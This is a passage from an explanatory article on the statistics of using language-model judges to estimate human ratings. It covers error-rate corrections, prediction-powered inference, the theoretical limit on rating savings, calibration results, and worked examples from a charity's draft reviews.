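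Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real models. The judge, Mistral Large, marked answers to biology questions from a test with a known answer key. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put Qwen 12.7 points ahead. Correcting both models with shared error rates put Qwen 33 points ahead, with an interval of 19 to 49 points that wrongly ruled out a lead for Gemma. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false lead but left an interval running from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's.

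Sharing a correction between models can be unsafe even when their error rates are similar. On mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be due to chance. The models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Qwen 8.9 points ahead, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each AI model and treating a clear difference as a warning, but not treating the lack of one as proof that sharing is safe.

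*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a different estimator, which includes the judge's error rates in the calculation. One version lets those rates vary between groups of answers, but an evaluator still needs some evidence about the rates in each group.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require any assumption about the judge's error rates. It measures the judge's average error on the rated sample and removes that error from the rest:

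estimate = judge's average on unrated answers + (human average − judge's average on rated answers)

In the charity's sample, the judge accepts 71% of drafts and a typical adviser accepts 58%. Suppose the judge accepts 68% of the other 2,760 drafts. The estimate is then 68 + (58 − 71) = 55%. It is lower than the advisers' 58% because the judge accepts a smaller share of the other drafts, which suggests that they are slightly worse than those in the sample.

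The method is right on average, however bad the judge is, provided that the rated answers are a random sample of the answers in question. A bad judge does make the estimate noisier. To avoid this, the evaluator can give the judge's information a weight:

estimate = human average + weight × (judge's average on unrated answers − judge's average on rated answers)

best weight = covariance of human and judge scores ÷ (variance of judge's scores × (1 + rated answers ÷ unrated answers))

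For the charity, the best weight is 0.118 ÷ (0.206 × 1.087) = 0.53, which gives an estimate of 58 + 0.53 × (68 − 71) = 56.4%. Fiedler shows that the sensitivity-specificity correction is the same formula with a weight of 1 ÷ J. The table compares four weights, counting one adviser's verdict per draft.

| Method | Weight | Estimated share | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' ratings alone | 0 | 58.0% | ± 6.2 points |
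| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 0.53 | 56.4% | ± 5.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 1 | 55.0% | ± 6.1 points |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 2.06 | 51.8% | ± 11 points |

With the best weight, the 240 human ratings combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as about 320 human ratings alone. This is a useful gain, but the equivalent sample is still far smaller than the judge's 3,000 verdicts.

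An estimate corrected with a single human sample can still be wrong. In Fiedler's biology test, prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points. The interval, 6 to 24 points, narrowly excluded the true lead of 4.8.

### What determines the saving

If the judge scores a practically unlimited number of answers, the value of the human ratings increases by this factor:

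saving factor = 1 ÷ (1 − share of variance in human ratings that the judge explains)

The share of variance explained is the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings.

| Correlation with human ratings | Variance explained | Value of 100 human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 8.5% | 109 |
| 0.53 | 28% | 139 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 200 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 526 |

A judge must therefore explain half of the variance in human ratings to halve the number of ratings needed. A judge that accepts everything explains none of the variance, so it doesn't reduce the number of ratings needed, even if its percent agreement is high.

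Disagreement among people also limits the saving. If this disagreement accounts for half of the variance in single ratings, even a perfect judge has a saving factor of only two.

### Calibration and savings in O\*NET-Bench

Lyu and Thompson tried to correct their judges' scores using worker ratings. They used isotonic calibration, which replaces each judge score with the average worker score for answers the judge scored similarly. The replacement never falls as the judge score rises. If workers averaged 6.5 on answers that a judge scored 4, a 4 would become 6.5. They fitted the replacements on four fifths of the tasks and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had tested every task.

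Calibration reduced the mean bias to at most 0.003 points for each of the 32 judges that scored nearly all the answers. But the best calibrated judge explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual worker ratings. Its typical error was 1.85 points, barely better than the 1.94 points from giving every answer the average score. Giving every answer the average score would also have left almost no mean bias, so removing a judge's bias doesn't show that its scores add useful information.

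Calibrating the average score did not fix the acceptance share either. The median error across judges was 24 percentage points with raw scores and still 10.7 with calibrated ones. Calibration pulls a weak judge's scores towards the overall average, so they bunch just below the pass mark of 7, as the word-frequency program's did. Directly calibrating the probability of acceptance reduced the error to at most 0.1 percentage points. Simply using the workers' acceptance share from the other tasks again did just as well.

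The researchers then tested whether judges could make estimates from a small set of worker ratings more precise. In repeated simulations, they kept the worker ratings for only 5% to 50% of the tasks and used them to estimate the average rating and acceptance share, with and without a judge. With raw judge scores and a tuned weight, the estimates varied 0.96 to 1.02 times as much as estimates from workers alone. Little further improvement is possible in theory, because a judge that explains 8.5% of the variance can reduce the margin of error by at most 4.3%. When the judge scores were given full weight, some judges made the estimates vary up to 1.8 times as much as estimates from workers alone.

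Calibrating the judge on the same small sample didn't make the survey's averages more precise. The resulting intervals were 2% to 12% wider than those from worker ratings alone, and the LLM judges did no better than the word-frequency program. Noise in the ratings may be part of the reason, since each answer had only one.

### Why a judge may save at most half the ratings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the AI model it evaluates cannot save more than half the human ratings. The theorem applies under these conditions:

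- People and the judge both give accept-or-reject verdicts.
- People rate a random sample, and the estimate must be right on average whatever the judge's error rates are.
- The judge agrees with people on at least half of the answers, but on no larger a share than people accept. If people accept 90% of a model's answers, the judge agrees with them on at most 90%.

In their proof, Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, to show that no method meeting these conditions is more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. The saving therefore can't exceed the factor given above. They then look for the combination of error rates at which the judge explains the most variance, and find that the judge always explains less than half of it.

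For example, suppose 90 of 100 answers are good and ten are bad, and the judge makes ten mistakes. If it accepts all ten bad answers, it accepts everything and provides no information. It is most informative if it rejects all ten bad answers and wrongly rejects ten good ones, so that only half of its rejections are correct. It then explains 44% of the variance, so 100 human ratings are worth 180. As the model and the judge both approach perfection, the variance explained approaches 50% and the saving factor approaches two.

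The limit rises gradually as the judge improves. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the saving factor can be at most four. The limit of two doesn't apply to the charity's judge, because it agrees with advisers on 77% of drafts and the advisers accept only 58%. Even so, its actual saving factor is only about 1.4.

In experiments, the factor stayed below two when GPT-4 judged each of six chatbots on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on their age. It matters most for new models, because an evaluator can't assume that an existing judge is better than the model being judged.

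Dorner and colleagues point out that larger savings are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A rubric written by doctors might make checking easier in this way, because the judge only has to look for facts that experts have already listed. An evaluator could also avoid the limit by assuming that the judge's error rates are the same as for an earlier model, but that assumption failed in the biology test.

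### Detecting a constant bias with a few essays

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a judge is generally harsh or lenient may need very few ratings. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared five openly available models with human scores on three collections of essays. For each model, prompt and quality scored, they increased the sample five essays at a time until a 95% interval for the mean bias excluded zero. The median was five essays in two of the collections and ten in the third, but the maximum was 1,460. These are results for one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B:

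| Quality scored | Prompt | Mean bias | Essays needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 1 to 5 | Names of qualities only | −1.04 | 5 |
| Cohesion, 1 to 5 | Names of qualities only | −0.12 | 70 to 85 |
| Overall quality, 1 to 6 | Full rubric | −0.05 | 515 to 1,460 |

The results roughly follow a simple rule:

essays needed = (1.96 × standard deviation of the gaps between judge and human scores ÷ mean bias)²

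For cohesion, the study's other figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.56, which gives a sample size of 85 essays. An evaluator who collects exactly that many has only about a 50% chance of detecting the bias, because the average gap in a sample is as likely to be below the true bias as above it.

Measuring a bias well enough to correct it takes more ratings than detecting it. With five essays, the grammar bias would be uncertain by at least 0.55 points either way. Measuring it to within 0.1 points would take about 150 essays. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating such biases from small human samples and correcting them before using the scores. For grammar, subtracting the bias would raise quadratic-weighted kappa from 0.20 to roughly 0.49. The same correction would hardly improve the content scores in another essay collection, where kappa was 0.39, because the bias was only 0.18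 and most of the error varied from essay to essay.

### When to collect new ratings

If only the judge changes, the evaluator can run the new judge on the answers people have already rated, as Fiedler notes. This takes no human time, and evaluators should also do it after every prompt change. In the essay study, giving Llama 3.1 70B the full rubric changed its bias on cohesion from −0.12 to −0.55.

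Testing a new AI model normally requires new human ratings. Dorner and colleagues argue that a judge's bias can vary so much between models that evaluators have to estimate it separately for each one. If the charity added a seventh model with 500 drafts and wanted to estimate its acceptance share to within ten points, it would need about 94 ratings without the judge and about 70 with it. At five minutes per draft, the judge would save one adviser about two hours.

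Reusing old error rates would save more rating work, but checking that they still apply takes many new ratings. If advisers rated 100 drafts from the new model, they might reject about 42, which is only enough to estimate the judge's specificity to within 15 percentage points. With those 100 ratings, the charity could already estimate the new model's share directly.

Repeating a human study can become impossible. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI on executives' decisions, warns that adding newer models gets harder as an organisation loses access to the original experts, and that different experts would give different numbers. An evaluator can check whether the standard has changed by having each new panel re-rate some old answers.

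Regular checks are also worthwhile when neither model has officially changed, because users may start asking different questions. In Texas's state tests, people score a random tenth of answers, which could serve this purpose. But small samples reveal only large changes. The charity would know the judge's error in the acceptance share only to within about 13 points with 50 new ratings, and about 6 points with 240. It could add a few ratings each week and combine them over several months, but a sudden change would then take longer to show up.
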